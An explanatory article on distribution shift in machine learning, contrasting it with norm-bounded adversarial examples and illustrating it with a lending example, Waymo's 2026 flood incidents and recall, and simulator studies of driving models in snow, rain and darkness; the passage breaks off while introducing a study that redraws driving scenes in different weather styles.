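# Distribution shift beyond adversarial examples: how weather, geography and economic change make models fail

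## What distribution shift is, and how it differs from an adversarial example

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can happen without an attacker, for example when the season changes, the model is used in another country or the economy turns. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives two typical cases: a self-driving model trained on too little night driving, and a stock-market model faced with a kind of event missing from its records.

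An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err. Researchers discuss both adversarial examples and distribution shift as problems of robustness, and either can make a model with an excellent test score fail. In most work on adversarial examples, the alteration must be tiny and must leave the right answer unchanged, but a flooded road or a housing crash can change a model's inputs greatly and can also change the right answer.

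### Why a test score holds only for similar data

A supervised model is a function f that turns an input x into a prediction of an outcome y. In driving, x may be a camera image and y the label "pedestrian". In lending, x is a loan application and y records whether the borrower later defaulted. Training starts from n past examples with known outcomes. A loss function L gives each prediction a penalty that grows with the error, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until the average penalty is small:

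(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

This is called empirical risk minimization. It assumes, as Adhikarla and colleagues explain, that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. The distribution, written p(x, y), gives the probability of each combination of input x and outcome y.

Developers usually hold back part of their data and score the finished model on it. Since the held-back examples come from p, like the training data, their average loss estimates the expected loss under p, and the estimate becomes more precise as the test set grows. For example, a 5% error rate on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. But if the model is used where examples follow another distribution q, its performance depends on the expected loss under q, which even a million more test images from p would not measure.

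Suppose a vision model gets 1% of daytime images and half of all night images wrong. If 1% of the test set shows night, the test error is about 1.5%, which looks fine. In a northern winter, when half the driving is in the dark, the same model gets 25.5% of images wrong. It was always this bad at night images, but the test set had too few of them to raise the test error much.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

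Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The standard scheme sorts distribution shifts by the factor that changes: p(x), the frequency of each input; p(y|x), the probability of each outcome given the input; p(y), the frequency of each outcome; or p(x|y), the frequency of each input among cases with a given outcome. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that predict students' performance, uses this scheme.

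In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. When it snows, a car's cameras capture images that were rare in training, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. A car that moves from the suburbs to the centre may meet five times as many cyclists, who look much like those in the suburbs. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends assuming label shift when the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms.

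In concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes, so the same input calls for a different prediction. Two mortgage applicants with identical incomes, debts and credit histories may carry very different risks if one applies before a fall in house prices and the other during it. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* describes concept shift as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, since p(y|x) is what a supervised model tries to estimate.

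Real events usually involve more than one of these shifts. A recession changes who applies for loans and also how likely each applicant is to repay. The definition of concept shift also has a gap. It compares p(y|x) before and after the shift, so it doesn't work for inputs that occur only before or only after. For example, a bank that has never lent to the self-employed has no old default rate for them, so it cannot tell whether the rate has changed. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) aims to fix this gap.

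### A lender with two groups of borrowers

A hypothetical lender's borrowers fall into two groups. The safer group makes up 80% of borrowers and defaults at a rate of 2%, while the riskier group makes up 20% and defaults at 10%. The overall default rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. The lender's model has learned both groups' default rates correctly and receives each applicant's group as an input. The table shows 10,000 borrowers under the original conditions and under three changes.

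| | Safer group | Riskier group | Actual defaults | Defaults the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 8,000 at 2% | 2,000 at 10% | 360 | 360 |
| Covariate shift | 6,000 at 2% | 4,000 at 10% | 520 | 520 |
| Concept shift | 8,000 at 4% | 2,000 at 20% | 720 | 360 |
| Label shift | 7,867 at 4.1% | 2,133 at 18.8% | 720 | 371 |

Under covariate shift, the mix moves to 60/40 and the overall default rate rises to 5.2%. The lender loses more money, but the model predicts the rise exactly because the rate within each group has not changed. Under concept shift, the mix stays at 80/20 while both groups' rates double. The overall rate rises to 7.2%, but the model still predicts 3.6%, half the actual rate.

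The AUC, which lenders often use to judge a model, would not expose that error. It is the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter (ties count as half). In this example the AUC is 0.68 before the rates double and 0.69 after. The model still ranks borrowers about as well, but its calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, is off by a factor of two.

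In the label-shift row, the profiles of defaulters and non-defaulters stay fixed while the share of defaulters doubles to 7.2%. By Bayes' rule, the default rate within each group must then rise, to 4.1% and 18.8%. Label shift therefore also changes p(y|x), but it multiplies every borrower's odds of default by the same factor, here 2.08, so a lender who knows the new overall rate can correct every prediction at once. The lender cannot tell from the overall rate alone whether label shift or the concept shift has happened, since both produce 720 defaults.

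The model stays accurate under covariate shift only if its inputs show which group each applicant belongs to. If the application form doesn't record the group, the model can do no better than predict 3.6% for everyone, and that prediction becomes wrong when the mix moves to 60/40. To the lender, applicants with identical forms now seem to have become riskier, which is by definition concept shift. Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift therefore depends partly on what the model's inputs include.

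Credit modellers often monitor their models with the population stability index, which compares the current shares of borrowers in each category with the shares at training. Forrest and Djurovic (2025), in *Drifts, Shifts and Instabilities in Scorecard Model Risk*, use a small invented dataset to show how the index can mislead. In one variant, a category grew from 1,000 borrowers to 6,010 while its default rate stayed at 0.2%. The index jumped to 0.75, but refitting the model barely changed its coefficients. In another variant, the category sizes barely changed and the index was only 0.005, but defaults in one small category rose from 5 of 100 borrowers to 47 of 142, and refitting reduced one coefficient from 2.25 to 0.23. The index missed this change because it tracks only p(x), the mix of borrowers, and not p(y|x), the probability that a given kind of borrower defaults.

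### Adversarial examples and norm-bounded perturbations

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a broad definition, under which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Because this definition depends on intent, a fallen stop sign counts as adversarial if a vandal knocked it over but not if the wind did, even though a car's camera may record the same image in both cases.

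Most research uses a narrower notion, which goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimization procedure to search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Changes that people could hardly see made a leading image network label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Random noise did far less harm. Handwritten digits with so much noise that people could barely read them were still labelled correctly 51% of the time, whereas much smaller optimized changes reduced accuracy to zero.

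The formal version fixes a limit ε (epsilon) and allows every change d whose size stays within it:

S = {d : ‖d‖ ≤ ε}

The double bars denote a norm, a measure of size. For images, this is usually the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, sets ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images in ten classes, and at 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, this means no pixel value may change by more than 8 steps for CIFAR-10 or 4 steps for ImageNet.

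*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies the maximum norm by the limited precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should ignore such differences too. The paper also explains why small changes can have a large effect. If a model takes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the harmful direction shifts the sum by ε × m × n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at ε = 4/255 the sum can move by about 2,360 times the average weight, even though no single pixel looks different.

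All this assumes that the correct label is the same everywhere inside the set. Croce and colleagues say that researchers choose ε with that aim, but the assumption is only approximate, and it is a poor approximation when ε is large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered images from a dataset of handwritten digits, trying to turn one digit into another within the limits then common for that dataset. People switched to a different digit for 21% of the images altered by an automated method at ε = 0.3, and for 88% of those altered by hand at 0.4. Those limits are about ten times 8/255, but the problem also occurs at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues estimated from a small human study that about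 10% of CIFAR-10 images attacked at that limit no longer fitted their original label.

The difference from distribution shift is easiest to see in the quantities that a developer would want to make small. In the standard form, from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the adversarial loss is the average, over examples (x, y) from p, of

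the largest value of L(f(x + d), y) for any d in S.

Under distribution shift, the expected loss is the average of L(f(x), y) over examples from the new distribution q. The adversarial version draws examples from the original distribution and takes the worst-case loss near each one, keeping the old label y. The adversarial definition therefore excludes concept shift, which changes the label. It also excludes most natural changes to the input, because even small ones can be large by the usual norms. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this is true by any of those norms when an image slides sideways by one pixel, which people would scarcely notice.

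### Two lines of research

Researchers studied distribution shift before adversarial examples. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela (2009) collected work on covariate shift and label shift, then called "prior probability shift". The terminology was inconsistent, so Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize it in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*.

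Adversarial examples attracted many more researchers after 2013, and the norm-bounded definition had a practical advantage. Under the broad definition, researchers need to know the true label of any input an attacker might invent, which made it difficult to work with, as Tramèr and colleagues note. The norm-bounded definition lets researchers reuse the label they already have, so a computer can search for errors and score the results without human labeling. Mądry and colleagues used the same search to train models on the worst perturbations found at each step. Their CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% under a strong attack at ε = 8/255.

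By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had counted well over fifty papers on defences that used nearly the same rules. They objected that these were "toy games" with no link to a specific security concern, since a real attacker would rarely limit the size of a change in this way. Researchers still use these rules, as in *VanillaBench* (2026), which draws on 98 CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard with changes limited to 8/255 and 30 ImageNet models with changes limited to 4/255. Accuracy under attack has risen considerably, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% on CIFAR-10, but it is still lower than accuracy on clean images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared four strong ImageNet models, and the best scored 79.7% on clean images and 62.3% under attack.

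Widely used benchmarks of natural shift came later. ImageNet-C, from 2019, applies computer-made fog, snow, blur and noise to ImageNet photographs. WILDS, first released at the end of 2020, collects real-world shifts, such as those between hospitals or between regions of the world. RobustBench has a leaderboard for corruptions like those in ImageNet-C, but unlike its scoring for attacks, it averages a model's accuracy over all corruption types and severities instead of searching for the worst one. Research on adversarial examples and research on distribution shift have stayed largely separate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a doctoral thesis, covers perturbations and distribution shifts in separate parts, and the WILDS datasets appear only in the part on distribution shifts.

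## Robotaxis on flooded roads: Waymo in 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. In May 2026 it offered paid rides in 11 US cities (TTNews, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*) and provided more than 500,000 paid trips a week (The Next Web, *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods*). Flooding disrupted the service several times that year. Waymo cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio and Atlanta, and in San Francisco they stopped in front of it and held up traffic.

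### San Antonio and the recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The flood swept it into a creek. Nobody was hurt (The Washington Times, 2026).

The main public record of the fault is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. According to the report, on higher-speed roads a Waymo car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's driving system, including every Waymo vehicle that can drive without a person on board. Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles have the defect.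 Their production dates go back to March 2022, so some may have been on the road for four years before the San Antonio flood.

Waymo owns all the cars, so it could apply a remedy without waiting for customers to bring them in. It introduced an interim remedy on the day of the accident, and its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The interim remedy narrowed what the form calls the system's "approved scope of operation". Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The form mentions no change to what a car does once it has reached the water, and it describes the final remedy as still in development.

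NHTSA replied on 11 May with a letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), which lists the remedy as "not supplied" and requires Waymo to describe it in an amended report. Waymo's published report may already be a revision, since it is dated 6 May and the letter gives the report's date as 1 May, but it contains no final remedy. As of early December 2026, no later version appears to be public and Waymo does not appear to have announced a permanent remedy, though it may have improved the software without saying so. TTNews reported that on 21 May the company was still working on further updates for flooded roads.

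### Detecting water without stopping

An automated driving system has to recognize what is around the car and then decide how to respond. By Waymo's account, the system in San Antonio recognized the danger but responded too weakly. The Next Web states that the system had no rule requiring it to stop for water. This may be right, but it is the outlet's inference, because Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect blank on the recall form. The system could also have had such a rule but applied it only when it was certain enough that the water was too deep. Waymo was more specific about another recall, which involved cars that entered freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it named both wrong priorities and a failure to recognize the zone.

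The flood report also doesn't explain why the defect was limited to higher-speed roads. Stopping distance could be part of the reason. A car that brakes at a moderate 3 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 53 metres from 40 mph, so on a faster road it has to start braking farther from the water, with a poorer view of it. A sudden stop in fast traffic also risks a rear-end collision, which might lead engineers to prefer slowing down. But these are guesses, and the San Antonio car had time to slow.

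It may seem strange that anyone would build a car to drive into water it has detected. But most water on roads is harmless, and a taxi that stopped for every puddle would be useless in the rain. Water also hides the road surface, so the car has to estimate the depth from indirect signs. Suppose r is the probability that the water is too deep. Stopping is then the better choice when

r × (cost of driving into deep water) > (1 − r) × (cost of stopping for nothing).

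If driving into deep water is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever r is above about 1%.

But r depends on the weather as well as on what the sensors pick up. In an invented example, a certain sensor reading is 20 times as likely for deep water as for shallow water. On an ordinary wet day, one patch of water in 10,000 is too deep to cross. By Bayes' rule, the reading then means a 0.2% chance of deep water, so the car should drive on. In a flash flood, one patch in 20 is too deep, and the same reading means a 51% chance, so the car should stop.

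This example is a label shift because deep water has become far more common, while deep and shallow water each look the same as before. A system tuned on ordinary rain would keep driving, even if its sensors and recognition software worked as well as ever. Real floods probably bring covariate shift too, since fast brown water across a whole road doesn't look much like a puddle. Waymo has not made public how often such scenes occurred in its training data.

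The San Antonio accident probably involved both a shift in conditions and a gap in the rules for responding to it. The evidence for the gap is stronger, because Waymo itself declared it a defect. As a permanent remedy, training on thousands of extra flood images could help the system recognize deep water more reliably, but it would not help much if the system kept driving after a correct detection. A strict rule to stop for any water that might be impassable would address that, but it would also cause many needless stops.

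A flood warning can help with the problem of frequency, because the operator learns that deep water has become more likely before any car meets it. The interim remedy relied on this kind of information, but the information came too late in Atlanta a month later.

### Atlanta, one month later

On 20 May more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta, according to Witherite Law Group, which cites local reporting. An empty Waymo car sat in floodwater for about an hour. TTNews reported that the car drove onto a flooded road and got stuck, but Waymo said that it "encountered a flooded road and stopped", which sounds as if it stopped before entering the water (quoted in Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*).

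A fuller version of Waymo's account reconciles the two: the car stopped, but only after entering the flooded area. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Robotaxis Have To Take A Break In Atlanta* (2026) quotes a local news outlet that attributed this version to a company spokesperson. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported that footage showed a Waymo car in Atlanta in water almost up to its headlights.

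Waymo said this was the only car in Atlanta that needed recovery and that the flooding had held up "a handful" of others. One of them was carrying Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), whose 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. The car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park. Knudsen said a customer service agent had to reverse it out. Waymo disputed this, saying its staff can suggest manoeuvres and give the car information but cannot drive it remotely.

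About 15 minutes later the car entered a flooded road at normal speed, Knudsen told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. It jerked, stood still for five to ten minutes and then got itself out. It stopped for the third time under a bridge, where it got stuck in the right lane. The water was deeper there, and cars in the left lane were getting through more easily. A human driver eventually took Knudsen home.

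Her account suggests a different fault from the one in San Antonio, where the car had at least slowed. She also told WSB-TV that the car slowed less than she had expected before it hit the water. The system may have missed the water or judged it shallow, and a passenger cannot tell which. The cars passing on the left at the bridge were a useful clue to the depth, but the system apparently did not use it. Human drivers also misjudged the storm or had no chance to avoid it. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that the downpour and debris-clogged drains left several vehicles submerged on the Downtown Connector, the motorway through central Atlanta.

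Waymo said its new precautions failed because roads flooded before the National Weather Service, the US government's forecaster, had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, Tolomia reported. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that official alerts were just one of the inputs to its weather monitoring. That reasonably answers the charge that it waits passively for alerts, but it also means that none of the other inputs led it to take its cars off the streets in time.

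Even a timely alert might not have been enough, because the interim remedy targeted higher-speed roads. The Next Web reported that the stranded car was on a street in Midtown Atlanta, and Knudsen's car got into trouble in a car park and on city streets. Nobody has reported the speed limits there. If they were low, the new restrictions may have left those streets open to Waymo's cars regardless of the forecast.

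Waymo's report to NHTSA describes the interim remedy as limits on where and when the cars could drive, and dates it to 20 April, a month before the Atlanta storm. The Next Web called it a software patch, released less than two weeks before the storm, that had failed to stop the cars from driving into floods. But the remedy Waymo described would not have made cars already out in the storm handle water better, so Atlanta revealed gaps in the limits rather than a failure of new flood-handling software.

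On 21 May Waymo announced that it was pausing service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Service in San Antonio had been suspended since late April. Within days Waymo also paused service in Nashville, bringing the total to six cities, as the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* reported. The Atlanta pause lasted about a week.

### San Francisco in November

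On 18 November a storm flooded streets across San Francisco, and this time people complained that Waymo's cars would not move. Several of them caused traffic jams that day, according to Campbell (2026) in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. At about 10:20 in the morning, water spouting from manholes had flooded two lanes of Oak Street. One Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still passable, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*. The woman who filmed it wrote that the car was standing in the shallowest of the flooded lanes.

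By then, a passenger elsewhere in the city had spent an hour and a half on a trip from North Beach to Mission Bay, a few miles away. His car had pulled over more than ten times at flooded streets. He could no longer reach Waymo's support staff, and he guessed that too many other passengers were calling.

A car that stops is much better for its passengers than one that drives into a flood. Barmann reported that firefighters rescued two people from cars stranded in floodwater in another part of the city around the same time. There is no public evidence that Waymo had made its cars more cautious since the spring. The recalled defect concerned only higher-speed roads, so the cars may always have stopped for water on slower streets.

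The stopped car on Oak Street also shows that the harm from a needless stop varies, which the stopping rule described above did not allow for. On an empty street, a needless stop delays the passenger by a minute. In the only usable lane of a flooded road, it can trap everyone behind, including ambulances. If a needless stop becomes ten times as harmful and the harm from driving into deep water stays the same, the car should stop only when the chance of deep water is above about 9%, instead of 1%. A good decision then depends on the depth of each lane and on the traffic behind, and the car on Oak Street did not respond to either as a sensible driver would.

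Unlike the Atlanta storm, this one was expected. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced the number of cars on the road before it paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents compiled from press reports (*Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). By then the cars on Oak Street had been blocking traffic for some time. Even with a timely forecast, an operator must judge how bad the flooding will be and how many cars to withdraw.

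Before the next storm, Waymo paused its entire Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, citing public safety advisories and forecasts of severe rain and unusually high tides. City officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, ABC News reported in *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Waymo gave no date for resuming service, according to Barmann (2026) in *Monday Morning Headlines*.

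### Had the cars moved to a wetter climate?

Waymo was dealing with rain and flood warnings well before San Antonio. The record therefore doesn't support explaining the events of the spring as the result of Waymo developing its cars in dry western cities such as Phoenix, then taking them to the South, where they encountered heavy rain for the first time.

A federal crash report from October 2025, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes a driverless Waymo car that crashed in the rain and needed a tow. Waymo marked the trip as within the car's operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and times of day in which an automated vehicle is meant to drive. The entry does not identify what the car hit, so it shows only that Waymo already counted at least some rain as normal operating conditions.

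San Francisco provides better evidence. California regulators approved Waymo's commercial service there in August 2023. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported that the company had paused it once because of a flash flood warning. *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas* (Small, 2025) dates the pause to Christmas Day 2025. That was almost four months before the accident in San Antonio, so pausing for flood alerts was not new in April 2026. When San Francisco's streets did flood in November, the cars had trouble in a city they had served for years.

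Geography may still have mattered. The Next Web describes heavy rain as routine in Atlanta and San Antonio, and a service that expands into such cities will encounter sudden floods more often. But no public figures show how often Waymo's cars had encountered deep water in their earlier cities or how they handled it. Without those figures, it is fairer to describe the change as a shift towards more frequent and more severe flooding than as a move between climates.

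The size of the service also matters, because at 500,000 trips a week, a situation that arises once in a million trips will occur about every two weeks. The fleet has grown since the flood recall. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counted 4,488 driverless vehicles in November's recalls over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, about 18% more than in April. As the fleet grows, its vehicles could regularly encounter floods that were too rare to appear in a small fleet's test record, even if the weather doesn't change.

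### Keeping the cars out of the flood

Waymo's interim remedy and its pauses both restrict the operational design domain. Most other defences against distribution shift try to make the model work under new conditions, whereas a restriction leaves the model unchanged and tries to prevent its use in those conditions. In the notation of the previous section, the operator tries to keep the conditions of use, q, close to the training conditions, p, by refusing to drive when the two diverge.

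Waymo could impose its restrictions within a day, while the final remedy was still unfinished a month later. Restrictions also don't require the operator to know exactly how the system will fail in a flood, only that it might. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who specializes in automated driving, told TTNews that a pause was the responsible thing to do in the short term.

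The most obvious drawback of the pauses is lost service. San Antonio was without robotaxis for at least a month, and in late May the pauses covered six cities at once, some of them because of forecasts rather than incidents. Smith objects that people still have to get around in bad weather, so a taxi service that cannot run in it is not a lasting solution. ABC News reported that the 23 November pause began on a day San Francisco's mayor had recommended for errands and holiday travel. A city that came to rely on robotaxis would lose part of its transport when walking and cycling were hardest.

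A restriction also works only if the operator can tell in time that conditions have changed. If alerts came early enough for nine floods out of ten, pauses would prevent most encounters with deep water, but during the tenth flood each car would be as likely to drive into the water as before. Rain forecasts are an imperfect guide to flooded streets. In Atlanta, clogged drains contributed to the flooding, and on Oak Street the water came up through manholes. A burst water main can flood a road without any rain. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how its cars would respond to that, and the company did not answer.

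A pause stops new trips, but cars already on the road still have to reach a safe place through the conditions they are supposed to avoid. Knudsen's car first got stuck while trying to do this. A car that cannot go on will usually stop, and many are likely to stop at once because the same storm affects them all. They then all need help from the same support staff, who may be numerous enough only on a normal day.

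Waymo's cars had also run into trouble in San Francisco without any rain. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut in December 2025 that hit nearly one-third of the city and disabled traffic lights. KTVU reported that some of the company's cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to steer around them.

Restricting the domain can also delay a better remedy. Smith expects Waymo to need more training, simulation and data from flooded roads, which probably means a lot of driving with a person supervising or at the wheel. Floods are rare and brief, and unless Waymo sends out supervised cars when storms take its taxis off the road, its training data will continue to lack the conditions that caused the recall.

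## Driving models in snow, rain and darkness they were not trained on

Waymo can pause its robotaxis for a few hours or days during a flood. But a company that wants to run taxis all year in Detroit or Toronto needs a driving system that works at night and in snow, which may lie for weeks. Researchers have tried to measure, mostly in simulators, which of these conditions make driving models fail and which training methods help.

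### What bad weather does to sensors and roads

Most robotaxis combine cameras with lidar and radar. Lidar measures distance by timing the echoes of laser pulses, and radar does much the same with radio waves. Steven Waslander, who leads a winter-driving research programme at the University of Toronto, compared the three sensors in Changing Lanes' February 2025 interview *Automated Driving in Winter Conditions*. Precipitation harms cameras most. Lidar mostly still works, but snowflakes and fog scatter its pulses, which adds false points and loses real ones, especially at a distance. Radar is almost unaffected, but its picture is too coarse for a car to rely on radar alone.

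Darkness is mainly a problem for cameras, since lidar supplies its own light. Waslander described how his group trained networks on camera and lidar data from night drives. The networks did better when the group replaced the night images with plain black ones. The real images held a little information, such as headlights, which made the networks slower to learn to rely on the lidar.

Snow also hides lane markings and alters the outlines of familiar objects. As a result, a car "might miss a vehicle, might miss a pedestrian", Krzysztof Czarnecki said in the University of Waterloo's *Teaching self-driving cars how to handle the worst of winter*, which introduced a public dataset of Canadian winter driving. People also behave differently in snow. Waslander mentions cars sliding through stop signs and people pushing cars out of snowbanks, situations that may be missing from a model's training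 data.

Then there is grip. A car that brakes as hard as the road allows needs a distance of

v² / (2 × μ × g)

to stop, where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction coefficient, a measure of grip. Typical values of μ are about 0.7 on dry asphalt, 0.2 on packed snow and 0.1 on ice. From 40 mph, the car needs about 23 metres on the dry road, 81 on the snow and 163 on the ice.

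The change in appearance is a covariate shift, but the loss of grip can be a concept shift. If black ice looks like wet asphalt on camera, the safe speed for the same image is now lower. More pictures of winter roads would not fix this unless the car had another way to tell how slippery the road was.

### Changing one condition at a time

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) studied which changes in the driving environment hurt a model's performance most. They described each environment by five factors: country or city, season, weather (dry, rain or snow), day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They trained models in one environment and tested them in others that differed in one, two or three factors.

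The researchers ran the tests in VISTA, a simulator that rebuilds scenes from recordings of real drives. It runs in closed loop, meaning the model's steering determines what its camera shows next, so small errors can build up. Each run was set to last 200 steps, or just under seven seconds at 30 steps a second. It counted as a success unless something ended it early, such as a collision or leaving the road. The researchers made 100 runs in each environment.

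The study compared three kinds of network that turn a camera image directly into driving commands: a fully connected network, a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. All three were trained on 14 recorded drives on country roads, on dry summer days with other cars present. Averaged over the unfamiliar environments, the fully connected network succeeded in 36.9% of runs, the convolutional network in 40.4% and the transformer in 57.2%. With 16 consecutive frames as input instead of one, the transformer's success rate fell to 49.2%.

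Foundation models, which are networks already trained on huge, general collections of images, made a much larger difference. Mallak and Maalouf kept three of them frozen, so that training on driving data could not alter them, and fed their output to a small transformer that learned to drive. Average success rose to 84.0% with DINO, 86.4% with CLIP and 88.5% with BLIP-2. But the BLIP-2 version took about 2.4 seconds to process each image, during which a car at 40 mph travels more than 40 metres. DINO needed only about 40 milliseconds, so it is the more realistic choice.

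Of the common single changes, moving from country to city and from day to night did the most harm, each lowering the success rate by an average of about 31% from its level in training conditions. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by about 10%, and rain by about 7%. Going from summer to autumn lowered it by 10%, and from summer to spring by 15%. The paper also reports a drop of 85% from autumn to spring, but the only autumn-trained model it describes learned from a single recorded drive, so the drop may be due as much to the shortage of data as to the season.

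The worst combinations paired a change of season with a change from day to night. Going from spring to summer and from day to night together cut success by 81%, and adding animals increased the drop to 83%. Moving from a country road by day to a city at night cut success by 29%, slightly less than either change alone. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes up for some of the darkness.

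The BLIP-2 model, trained only on dry country roads by day, succeeded in 60.6% of city runs on a dry day, 84.8% at night and 80.7% in daytime rain. Street lights cannot explain why rain would help. Another possible explanation is that the dry daytime recording showed a difficult street, since VISTA replays real drives and a new condition usually means a new recording, perhaps of another street. The averages also cover few environments. The BLIP-2 model appeared to do better after three changes (89.8%) than after two (87.6%), but the first figure averages only three environments, including a snowy country road with animals where the model succeeded 98.7% of the time.

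Snow itself caused this model little trouble. Although it was trained only on summer days, it completed 99.1% of runs on a snowy winter road with cars.

### More training data, or more varied data

Mallak and Maalouf report that increasing the training set from 5 recorded drives to 14 raised average success by 11.8 points, but the smaller set was recorded in spring and the larger one in summer. When both sets came from summer, the transformer's average success rose from 52.4% to 57.2%, a gain of 4.8 points. The content of the recordings mattered about as much as their number. Training on one autumn drive gave an average success of 51.5%, while training on five spring drives gave 45.4%.

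The paper recommends training on snowy winter days if a model is likely to face only one change at a time, because a transformer trained that way succeeded in 98% of runs after a single change, compared with 65% for the one trained on summer days. The comparison may be unfair, because only one of the 15 unfamiliar environments behind the summer model's scores is a single change away from a snowy winter day with cars. That change, from cars to animals, is one of the mildest, while the summer model's single changes included night and the city. Over all the tests, winter training gave a success rate of 50.9%, slightly less than summer training.

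There is better evidence for training on varied environments. Mallak and Maalouf trained the BLIP-2 model on one, two and then three environments. This is a simple form of domain generalization, which means training on several known environments in the hope of doing well in an unseen one. The table shows some of the success rates, with a dash where the paper gives none.

| Test environment | Country, summer day | Plus country, summer night | Plus city, summer day |
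|---|---|---|---|
| Country, dry summer day, cars | 100% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Country, snowy winter day, cars | 99.1% | 99.4% | 94.1% |
| Country, dry summer night, animals | 86.2% | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| City, dry summer day, cars | 60.6% | 70.1% | – |
| City, dry summer day, animals | 63.6% | – | 87.5% |
| City, rainy summer day, cars | 80.7% | 78.7% | 93.1% |

Adding one city environment to the training data improved driving considerably in other city environments but lowered scores in the snow by a few points. Adding night drives had mixed results and did not help even on a country road at night with animals. Variety therefore helped most when the new data resembled the conditions that had caused trouble, and a developer has to know those conditions beforehand.

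### The same road in different weather

A model that fails on a snowy road may be confused by the snow or by the road. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, separate the two by treating a driving scene as a combination of appearance A and geometry G:

P(A, G) = P(A|G) × P(G)

The researchers used an image generator called Flux to redraw 2,304 real driving scenes in ten styles each, changing only the appearance and keeping the geometry fixed, including the road layout and the positions of other cars. Some styles imitate conditions a car might meet, such as heavy snow, heavy rain and dusk, but none of the ten is a night scene. Others, such as a faded vintage photograph, are only visual stress tests.

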